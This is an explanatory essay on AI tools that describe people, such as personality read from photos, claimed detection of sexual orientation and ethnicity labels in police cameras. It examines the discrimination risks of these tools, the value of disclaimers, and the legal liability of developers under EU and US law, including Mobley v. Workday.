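When a description has no stated purpose, people can easily use it to discriminate, even if its developer meant it for something harmless. Another employer who wanted to screen Marta out by her extraversion score would still have to get the score from the hospital. A tool that needs only a photograph removes that obstacle, because anyone can use it on people who never answered a question.

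### Personality from a photograph

Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used such a tool in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* to study how personality relates to success at work. Large personality surveys with career data are rare, so the economists estimated the Big Five traits of about 96,000 MBA graduates from their LinkedIn photographs.

Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) introduced the tool in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*. They collected personality questionnaires and photographs of themselves from 12,447 volunteers, and trained neural networks to predict the questionnaire answers from the faces. The economists used a version trained on data from 128,453 people.

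The photo scores matched the volunteers' own answers only loosely, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.36. If both follow bell curves, someone who used the scores to guess which of two people rated themselves higher on a trait would be right 54 to 62% of the time. The economists note that ratings by peers, such as co-workers, don't match self-ratings much better, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.41. None of the MBA graduates took a personality test for the study, so the scores' accuracy for them is unknown.

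The researchers didn't know what the graduates earned, either. A workforce data company estimated each person's pay from details such as job title, employer, location and seniority. The pay results therefore reflect the kinds of jobs people held and can't show whether one of two colleagues with the same title earned more.

The March 2025 draft by Guenzel and colleagues gives the size of the associations. For each outcome, the researchers combined the five scores into a single prediction, then compared the fifth of people with the most "desirable" scores with the fifth with the least desirable:

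| Outcome | Difference for men | Difference for women |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in first job, allowing only for graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Pay in first job, allowing also for race, age, attractiveness, photo features and school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Pay growth over the next five years | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Time with first employer | 20% | 37% |

With the fuller set of controls, Black men earned 3.5% less than white men in their first jobs, and Black women earned 7.3% less than white women. The association between photo scores and pay is therefore similar in size to a racial pay gap, but it is of little use for predicting any one person's pay. For a man with average first-job pay, 4.3% is about $6,700 a year, while the middle half of the men earned between $89,000 and $179,000.

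"Desirable" is an evaluation, and the researchers derived it from the data by counting whatever mixture of scores went with higher pay as desirable for pay. The mixture differed by outcome and group. Extraversion went with higher pay but lower-ranked business schools, and conscientiousness went with faster pay growth for men but slower growth for women. This method can never produce a negative gap, and chance inflates the gap in small samples. That may be partly why the difference in men's pay reached 22% in a much smaller set of records from leading business schools.

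### What the scores might really measure

The photo scores may reflect appearance, grooming or group membership as much as personality. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, include the study by Kachur and colleagues among several that never established construct validity, which is evidence that a measure captures what it is named for. They accept that such algorithms find real patterns in photographs, but they object to calling a pattern "conscientiousness" before ruling out other explanations. Gizmodo called the MBA study "AI phrenology", after the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

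Guenzel and colleagues offer several possible reasons for a real link between face and personality. Genes and hormones can affect both, and people may grow into the character that others expect of them. The researchers also accounted for smiles, glasses, blur and signs of digital editing. Scores were similar across two photographs of each of 273 people, taken eight years apart on average.

This shows that the tool detects something lasting, but skin colour, face shape and a habit of dressing smartly can last eight years too. The control for race was also rough. Guenzel and colleagues estimated race from names and photographs, and their estimates correlated with self-reported race at 0.77 for Black graduates and only 0.51 for Hispanic graduates. Some of the effect of race could therefore remain in the personality scores.

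Another reason for doubt is that the men's photo scores for conscientiousness, extraversion and openness correlated with each other at 0.64 to 0.74, although the Big Five are supposed to be separate traits. Among women, conscientiousness and extraversion correlated at only 0.03. Kachur and colleagues trained separate networks for men and women, and one possible explanation is that the men's network uses the same visual cue for several traits.

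Someone forecasting pay needn't care whether a conscientiousness score partly measures expensive haircuts, because if employers reward those haircuts, the score will help predict pay. But an employer who hires by that score will favour the people whom employers already favour, while believing that it is choosing them for their conscientiousness.

### The researchers' disclaimer

Guenzel and colleagues say nobody should read their research as support for using photo scores in hiring. They call the inference of personality from faces statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form". They think discrimination by race or gender may not be the most pressing concern, because developers can program a screening system to give groups equal outcomes. The ban on separate cut-offs would make that difficult for US employers.

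The researchers are more troubled by choices within a group. An employer might reject a white man because white men with similar faces tend to have less desirable scores. He can't easily change his face, and if he works hard to become more organised, his photograph may not show it. Guenzel told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that such tools could overlook personal growth and so discourage it.

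This disclaimer is serious and candid, but the abstract of the same draft calls the photo scores "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes". Another abstract of the project, *AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes*, notes that the scores are available to all employers and harder to manipulate than a survey. The 2026 abstract no longer calls the scores suitable for hiring. It recommends them for research and describes their growing use by industry as an ethical concern.

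Guenzel and colleagues clearly foresaw that employers would be interested, and some companies already were. In their slides, they quote the hiring-software company HireVue, which once claimed that its video assessments gave "excellent insight" into social intelligence and personality. The economists also can't enforce their own disclaimer. Kachur's team controls the algorithm and gave them access through an online service, so only that team could turn an employer away.

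### Sexual orientation and the argument from warning

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns a 2018 paper by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. They used existing facial recognition software and 35,326 photographs from an American dating website to test whether a program could tell gay people from straight people. KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication* reports that, when shown one gay and one straight person, the program correctly identified which was which 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. All the people in the photographs were white.

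According to Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* (2022), the figures rose to 91% and 83% when the program had five photographs of each person. But 91% doesn't mean that 91% of the men it picks out are gay. In their example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, the 100 men with the highest scores would include 47 who are gay and 53 who are straight.

*Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) makes the same point with a simpler flag. Suppose 4% of people are gay and the flag is right for 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. Among 10,000 people, it will correctly flag 360 of the 400 who are gay and wrongly flag 960 of the 9,600 who are straight. Only 27% of the 1,320 people flagged are gay. If a government that punishes homosexuality acted on the flag, it would persecute all of them.

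Wang and Kosinski defended publishing their study as a warning. In *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study*, Kosinski (2017) argued that governments and companies already used this technology and knew what it could reveal, but that the public did not know. In his view, the study exposed an existing danger without adding to it. Kosinski told Simmons (2021) that start-ups had filed patents on such tools between 2008 and 2012. He said that he and Wang had first shared their results with policymakers and groups that protect LGBTQ people, and had published only after reading press reports about companies selling the technology. He also admitted that a warning to the public informs dictators as well.

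The critics objected that the study was wrong and that it was dangerous. The Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, two American gay rights organisations, called it "junk science". The critics also said it might encourage the invasion of privacy it warned about. Both objections can be true, because even if the method can't reveal anyone's orientation, police who wrongly trust it can still arrest people.

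Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell developed the scientific objection in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* Wang and Kosinski had emphasised differences in face shape and suggested that hormones before birth might explain them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that seven yes-or-no questions about traits such as makeup, hair, glasses and outdoor work could pick out the lesbian from a pair of women 70% of the time, which makes the program's 71% much less impressive. They also argued that apparent differences in face shape could come from the angle at which people take selfies.

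This is a strong objection to the hormone theory, but it does little to weaken the warning. Kosinski and Wang reply that grooming can expose someone just as surely as bone structure can, and that people make many grooming choices without noticing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that the privacy concern remains, though they blame mass surveillance more than AI.

The program's accuracy is also disputed. Gelman (2024) published an anonymous reanalysis in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* but had not checked the work. In that reanalysis, the program did little better than guessing after the analysts shuffled the shared data and repeated the original selection of photographs. But Kosinski and Wang cite two successful replications with independent data, including Leuner (2019), *A Replication Study*. The general finding that photographs carry some information about orientation therefore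 doesn't depend on the original dataset, though the exact figures might.

As evidence that their warning was worth giving, Kosinski and Wang point to Kosinski's 2013 study, which showed that Facebook "Likes" reveal intimate traits. Within weeks, they write, Facebook stopped making Likes public. That warning worked because one company could fix the problem, but no company can hide everybody's face. Kosinski and Wang doubt that privacy laws will be enough, so they put their hope in tolerance. A reader of Gelman's blog who had raised the dangers with the researchers said that queer artists and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were already studying the issue.

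Kosinski's claim that the study was of no value to people who want to invade privacy is also hard to accept. A company selling such a tool could cite an accuracy figure from a leading journal in its advertising, even if the software was already free. The case for publishing some warning was good, but the speculation about hormones was unnecessary for a warning and weakened the case.

Newer models may contain similar associations even if no one built them to detect sexual orientation. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested AI-generated pictures of "gay" and "straight" people. Even when the pictures were cropped to the face, the two sets were easy to separate, with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.52 for sets that should not differ. Because the people in the pictures don't exist, the result measures what the systems associate with each word and doesn't show that anyone could identify real people's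 orientation this way.

### Ethnicity labels in police cameras

Some surveillance products have labelled people by ethnicity. In April 2019, the New York Times reported that Chinese police were using facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the western region of Xinjiang. In one month, a system in the city of Sanmenxia checked 500,000 times whether a resident was Uyghur. One developer, CloudWalk, had advertised that its system could alert the police if six Uyghurs appeared within 20 days in a neighbourhood where only one had lived before.

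In December 2020, the Washington Post and IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, described a 2018 test report from Huawei's website. According to the document, face recognition software from Megvii, another Chinese company, had passed a test of a "Uyghur alarm" on Huawei's equipment. Huawei replied that this was only a test with no real-world application, and Megvii said its systems were not designed to target or label ethnic groups. Later that month, after similar reports about its cloud business, Alibaba said it had never intended its technology to target ethnic groups and had removed ethnic tags from its products.

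The flag "Uyghur: yes" doesn't by itself rate anyone as better or worse, but calling it an "alarm" is an evaluation, because it implies that a Uyghur's presence is a danger. At the time, the Chinese authorities were holding Uyghurs in mass detention camps in Xinjiang, as newspapers around the world had reported. A company that offered such a flag to the police could hardly have expected them to use it harmlessly.

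The same kind of label can serve a good purpose. Guenzel and colleagues also classified people's race from photographs, to separate its effects from those of personality. An auditor might do so to find out whether an employer discriminates. These uses differ from harmful ones in who receives the label and what they can do to the person it describes. A developer usually knows at least who receives it.

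### What a disclaimer can achieve

The value of a disclaimer depends on how likely the harmful use was when the developer released the description.

| The harmful use | Example | What a disclaimer achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable | Face-matching software whose developers didn't know that it could reveal sexual orientation | Nothing at first, because nobody can warn against a use they haven't thought of |
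| Foreseeable but secondary | Photo personality scores, released for research and then used in hiring | Informs careful users and gives the developer grounds to cut off others |
| The likely main use | An ethnicity flag for police who persecute that ethnic group | Almost nothing for the subjects |

It isn't reasonable to blame developers for failing to mention a harmful use they couldn't have foreseen, but that excuse no longer holds once the use is widely known. Kosinski thought that the developers of the face-matching software he used probably didn't know it could sort people by sexual orientation. Since his paper made headlines in 2017, developers of such software can't easily claim ignorance. This is a benefit of publishing a warning, even for readers who doubt the science.

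A disclaimer is most useful when most users have a legitimate purpose and a minority don't. A university researcher who reads that photo scores aren't fit for hiring may decline to share them with a company. The disclaimer does little to stop an employer who wants the scores anyway, unless the developer checks who is asking and refuses access. A disclaimer can also be too vague. Recruiters learn nothing from "Not for discriminatory use", because few of them think they discriminate. "Do not use these scores to select applicants" is specific enough for users to follow and developers to enforce.

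If discrimination is the likely main use, a disclaimer mainly protects the developer's reputation. The police would buy an ethnicity alarm because it labels ethnicity, so if the developer asked them in the manual not to target ethnic groups, that request would conflict with their reason for buying it. The developer's main decision is whether to supply the label at all.

These categories depend on the customer as well as the tool. Research is the main use of a personality score from a photograph when the developer gives it only to universities. If the developer starts selling it to recruitment agencies, hiring becomes the main use, regardless of the purpose stated in the original paper.

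### Withdrawing the description

Some developers have gone further than a disclaimer and stopped producing certain descriptions. In 2020, Google decided to label people in images "person" instead of "man" or "woman". In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop estimating emotional states, gender, age, smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup. New customers lost these features immediately, and existing ones had a year to stop using them. Microsoft said there was no scientific consensus on how to define emotions and warned that such estimates could lead to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It kept some of the features for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

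Developers of general-purpose models can't withdraw a description as easily, because their models will attempt almost any request, so they rely on rules for users instead. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to classify people by their personal traits or biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited using biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. EU law has also banned this, with narrow exceptions, since February 2025. A company's policy binds only people who use its own service, and the company can enforce it only if it notices a violation. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer faces no such check.

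Withdrawal makes casual misuse harder. An advertiser who might have sorted customers by gender because the service included the label now has to look for another tool. A determined user will probably find one, which is why Kosinski thinks concealment can't protect people. He argues that those who stand to profit will develop the capability first. He is right about capable and motivated companies, but it doesn't follow that a large developer should supply the labels for them.

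Withdrawing a description also takes it away from people with good reasons to use it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recount that Google's own researchers used software that classifies faces by gender to show that men were seen and heard nearly twice as often as women in Hollywood films. Repeating that study would require gender labels from another source. Guenzel and colleagues used Microsoft's Face service to measure facial expressions so they could check whether smiles explained their results. A developer can preserve some of these uses by limiting access to approved purposes, as Microsoft did for blind users, but then someone has to judge the applications for access.

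### When hiding information backfires

Withholding a description can also lead users to rely on stereotypes instead. The best evidence comes from US "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. They aim to help people with records, and many supporters hoped they would also help Black applicants, who are more likely to have a record.

In an invented example, 30% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants have a record, and an employer will interview only people who are less than 20% likely to have one. If the employer can ask about records, it interviews 70 out of 100 Black applicants and 90 out of 100 white applicants. If it can't ask and guesses by race instead, it interviews all the white applicants and none of the Black ones, including the 70 who have no record but can't show it.

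Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested this in an experiment published in 2018. They sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after bans on asking about criminal records on job applications took effect there. They randomly varied whether the applicant's name suggested he was Black or white and whether he had a criminal record. Employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. Among employers who had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the ban and 43% more after it.

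Agan and Starr concluded that employers probably overestimated the racial difference in criminal records. Because the researchers assigned names and records at random, the experiment is good evidence about callbacks. It doesn't show who would have got the jobs, or whether applicants whom one employer ignored found work with another.

In a 2020 paper, Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen studied employment itself by comparing places that introduced the policies at different times. They estimated that a ban reduced the employment of young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. This result has proved less secure. Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected errors in how the paper had recorded the laws. They found about the same effect in the survey that Doleac and Hansen had mainly used, but no significant effect in a much larger survey.

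Other research has been more favourable to the policies. Also in 2020, Terry-Ann Craigie found that they raised the chance of public employment for people with convictions by about 30%, with no evidence of discrimination against young, low-skilled minority men. Public employers may follow stricter hiring procedures than the shops and restaurants where many young men apply, which could explain some of the difference. So removing the question probably widened the racial gap in callbacks at the employers Agan and Starr studied, but it is uncertain whether Black men ended up with fewer jobs overall.

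These studies don't show that developers should supply every description they can. A criminal record is usually a reliable fact about an individual, and a clean one can disprove a prejudiced assumption about that person. The photo personality scores are too inaccurate to disprove much, so an applicant loses little if a recruiter never sees them. An ethnicity flag can't correct a prejudice against an ethnic group, because it only helps a prejudiced user identify whom to treat badly.

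Removing facts is most likely to backfire when they would count in someone's favour. If a developer removed applicants' reasons for leaving their jobs, to protect those who left because of illness or childcare, Marta would lose the one fact that explains her four months at the clinic.

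## Who is liable when one party scores and another decides?

Under both EU and US law, an employer that discriminates is liable for its own decision, even if it bought the score from someone else. By December 2026, courts and legislators had made developers answerable too in some situations, including for outputs that contain no verdict. Many of the claims are still undecided, and no court appears to have found yet that the developer of a hiring score discriminated, so we can learn more from the American cases about what applicants may argue than about what they can prove.

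### When the score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sends lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay a debt. After a lender turned down a woman known in court as OQ, she asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It added that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

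Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In SCHUFA's view, its automated score was not a decision. An applicant could then lose this protection entirely if an employee had approved the lender's refusal, because the refusal would not be fully automated.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the Court feared people would lose protection if the score counted only as preparation. The lender couldn't explain a calculation it hadn't made, and SCHUFA, the company that calculated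 the score, would have had no duty to explain it.

The result depended on what lenders did with the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's account, in which a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court gave no minimum figure. Suppose one hospital rejects 97% of applicants with low scores and 40% of those with high scores, while another rejects 55% and 45%. Probably only the first draws strongly on the score. Even if the developer sold both hospitals the same software with the same disclaimer, it would have made an automated decision only about the first hospital's applicants. A developer therefore needs to find out how its customers use the scores to know its legal position.

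According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to object to be protected. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national law or made with the person's explicit consent. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly allowed SCHUFA's scoring.

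The ruling concerned credit, but the GDPR's preamble also gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. If a recruiter rejects nearly everyone with a low score, the developer of the hiring tool could therefore fall under the same rule. However, the ruling doesn't make the developer liable for discrimination. A score can be an unlawful automated decision even if it treats every group alike.

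In 2025, the Court clarified what people can learn about such a score. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the standard that the explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

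Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. The developer might instead explain how the result would have changed if some of the person's data had been different. In Marta's case, it might say that she would have avoided the flag with an extraversion score of 69 instead of 78. If the developer claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to the regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

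This right is more useful for finding mistakes than for finding indirect discrimination. Marta could learn that the system had recorded her four months at the clinic as a dismissal. But an explanation of her own score wouldn't show how often the system flags women or autistic applicants.

### When the law regulates the description itself

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies before anybody has acted on an output. It classes systems as high-risk if they are used for certain purposes, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing creditworthiness. The developer of a high-risk system must examine the system's training data for possible biases, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The user must assign competent staff to that oversight and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

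Article 6(3) has an exemption that seems well suited to non-evaluative outputs. A system for one of the listed purposes isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. A system can qualify by performing only "a preparatory task" for an assessment. A developer might argue that describing Marta only prepares for the recruiter's assessment of her.

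That argument fails for most descriptions of people, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles them. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. "Evaluate" here includes predicting what somebody will do, even without judging whether it is good or bad. Marta's trait score and a flag for the risk that she will leave would therefore both be profiling even if the recommendation were removed from her report.

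The Act's preamble gives simpler examples of preparatory tasks, such as indexing files or translating documents. Software that translated Marta's certificates into English could count as preparatory. A written summary of her application is harder to classify. Putting her past jobs into a standard order looks like file handling, but picking out her strengths means evaluating her, even if the language is mild.

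The Act also covers some uses that a developer didn't intend. If the hospital changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, for example by having a general chatbot rank applicants, Article 25 gives the hospital the legal duties of a developer.

These rules don't yet apply to hiring tools. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

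The amendments did not postpone the ban on social scoring, which has applied since February 2, 2025. Article 5 forbids AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personality if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a setting unrelated to where the data came from.

Suppose a company rates people's reliability by how they behave in online games and sells the ratings, and the hospital rejects Marta because hers is low. The ban can apply to both the company that scored her and the hospital that rejected her, since it covers selling such a system as well as using one. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm that the ban can apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. They also confirm that the ban allows lawful assessments with a specific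 purpose, so an ordinary credit score or a relevant job test isn't social scoring.

Fines for social scoring can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But regulators impose those fines, and the Act gives a rejected applicant no compensation. In 2025, the Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Someone like Marta would still have to rely on data protection law or her country's discrimination laws.

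### Workday as the employers' agent

The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over Workday's hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied.

Federal discrimination laws cover employers, their agents and employment agencies. Workday argued that as a software vendor it was none of these. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent. An agent in this sense is a third party that employers have given one of their traditional functions, in this case rejecting applicants. Judge Rita Lin saw no reason to treat software differently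 from a person doing the same job. At this stage she had to assume Mobley's factual allegations were true.

The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that those employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

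Judge Lin also described a vendor that would not be liable. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's developer isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She distinguished Workday's tools because they allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others.

A developer of pure descriptions falls between the two. A report that scores Marta 78 for extraversion doesn't reject her, but it contains a judgement that a spreadsheet wouldn't contain. Judge Lin hasn't had to decide such a case. In May 2025, however, she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim, and she described the common policy as the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. That description includes scoring, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI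 Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low standard.

Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that applicants screened only by an employer's own criteria can't join the case. That line will be hard to draw when the developer supplies the score and the employer chooses the threshold, since the gap between groups depends on both. Judge Lin has deferred deciding whether any disparity comes from Workday's algorithms or from its customers' preferences.

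The applicants have tried several other theories, with mixed results:

| Argument against Workday | Judge Lin's response |
|---|---|
| It is the employers' agent | Allowed to proceed, July 2024 |
| It is an employment agency | Dismissed, July 2024, because screening applicants isn't the same as finding them |
| It discriminated intentionally | Dismissed, July 2024, but the applicants may ask to restore the claim if they find evidence of intent |
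| Its tools have unequal effects by race, age and disability | Allowed to proceed, July 2024 |
| It is directly liable under California law | Allowed to proceed, June 2026 |

The June 2026 ruling matters most to developers who say that their customers make the decisions. Workday argued that under California law it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Judge Lin rejected this argument and held that a developer is directly liable for its own part in activities that the state's employment law regulates. Workday also argued that applicants outside California can't sue under the state's law. She rejected that too, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its California headquarters.

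She relied on the California Supreme Court's *Raines v US Healthworks Medical Group*, which held in 2023 that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable. The business medically screened people who had received job offers and allegedly asked them intrusive questions about their health. Like a questionnaire developer, it assessed applicants so that an employer could decide whether to hire them.

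The same June ruling let one applicant argue that Workday's tools use proxies for illness. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives the example of gaps in employment history. Workday repeated that its tools make no hiring decisions and said it tests them to make sure they don't harm protected groups.

The applicants can't check those tests. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that the bias-testing data were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Strydom reports that the court also refused the applicants' request for data on everyone who had applied to Workday's customers, because the data belong to the employers, who keep them in separate accounts that Workday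 isn't free to open. The evidence of discrimination is therefore divided between Workday, which scores the applicants, and the hundreds of employers that decide whom to hire.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its two filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Workday also says that its customers choose which features to switch on and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages.

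Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This supports Workday's point that a rejection alone doesn't prove the AI was responsible. But it isn't good evidence that the AI made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected. Testing that would require comparing the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer. Judge Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

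### Is a candidate's score a consumer report?

A second American lawsuit does not depend on proving discrimination. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software assesses applicants for large employers. They allege that Eightfold secretly scored applicants' "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that Eightfold allegedly labelled people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert", and drew on their social media profiles, location and online activity.

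The applicants argue that these outputs are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. That law regulates companies that assemble or evaluate information about people and supply it to others for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. It covers information on a person's character and "personal characteristics", whether or not the report recommends anything, so a label such as "introvert" could fall under it as easily as a record of unpaid debts.

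If the applicants are right, an employer would need an applicant's written permission before getting such a report, and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The developer would have to take reasonable steps to make the report accurate and investigate any information an applicant disputes. Marta would see the report before the recruiter rejected her and could explain that her clinic had closed, instead of finding out about the report years later in a lawsuit.

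Eightfold argues in its motion to dismiss that it isn't a consumer reporting agency. It says it makes software that employers use to analyse, for their own internal use, information that applicants have provided (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). This argument resembles the spreadsheet example in the Workday case, and its strength depends on disputed facts. An employer that uses software to sort its own application forms isn't buying a report from anyone, but the argument is weaker if the developer adds information from elsewhere on the internet, which is much closer to what a credit agency does.

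The case has moved to a federal court, which does not appear to have ruled yet on Eightfold's motion. Federal regulators are unlikely to help the applicants. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that algorithmic scores of workers can be consumer reports, but withdrew it in May 2025. The law did not change, so the court can still agree with the applicants.

### When a personality test is a medical examination

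Developers can't settle a test's legal status by giving it a neutral name. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), three brothers sued an American chain of rental stores that required employees seeking promotion to take a set of tests. The tests included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists use to help diagnose mental illness and which has scales for depression, paranoia and mania. Rent-A-Center counted each person's deviations from the results it wanted and promoted nobody with more than 12.

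The brothers argued that the test was a medical examination, which the Americans with Disabilities Act allows employers to give current employees only if it is job-related and necessary for the business. Rent-A-Center replied that it was measuring personality. No psychologist had interpreted the answers, and the company had scored them with a vocational method instead of a clinical one. Its expert pointed out that someone can score high on the paranoia scale without having a paranoid disorder.

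The federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin ruled for the brothers. It accepted that a high score isn't a diagnosis, but held that the scoring method didn't change the nature of the test. The MMPI was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and using it was likely to keep people with mental illness out of better jobs, whatever Rent-A-Center intended. The brothers did not have to show that the company had diagnosed anyone.

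The decision supports one part of the ACLU's argument about personality and emotion tests, that a test can ask about a disability even if its developer describes it as a measure of workplace traits. But the court relied heavily on what the MMPI was designed to do, and most such tests are further from medicine. A statement about reading faces, for example, may resemble one from an autism questionnaire even though it doesn't come from a tool that clinicians use for diagnosis. Guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, similarly treats a psychological test as medical if it is designed to identify a mental disorder, but not if it measures only traits such as honesty or habits.

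*Karraker* also held the employer liable, not the test's developer. Holding the developer liable would require a further argument, such as Mobley's claim that Workday acted as the employer's agent. Mobley alleges that personality tests on Workday's platform tend to reveal mental health disorders, but he uses this to argue that the tests have unequal effects.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

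The US government has largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact, or indirect discrimination. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. The agency had filed a brief supporting Mobley a year before the order.

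An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under the disparate impact provision that Congress added to the Civil Rights Act in 1991 themselves. The Workday case shows that courts will still hear disparate impact claims. In March 2026, Judge Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, may bring them under federal age discrimination law, as Bussing discusses in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal that decision before the case ends. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken the opposite view, so an older applicant in Chicago or Atlanta may have no such claim.

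The EEOC's retreat still hurts people harmed by a score, because they lose an investigator that can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit. Mobley's lawyers, by contrast, spent years asking for data and failed to get much of it. The loss is greatest for claims about neutral descriptions. Few developers intend to discriminate. Judge Lin has already dismissed the claim that Workday did, so the remaining federal discrimination claims against it all depend on disparate impact.

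Claims that don't depend on unequal effects are less exposed. The rule behind *Karraker* applies to a medical examination even if nobody compares disabled applicants with others, and the applicants suing Eightfold need only show that it produced consumer reports without following the rules for them. States can also enforce their own laws. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one.

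## Who ought to be responsible for the evaluation?

The hospital should answer to Marta if it rejects her, but the developer should share that responsibility because it does some of the evaluating before the hospital sees a score. Courts are still deciding who is liable in such cases. The moral question also covers who can defend the decision and whose idea of a good employee the decision reflects.

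### Whose decision was it?

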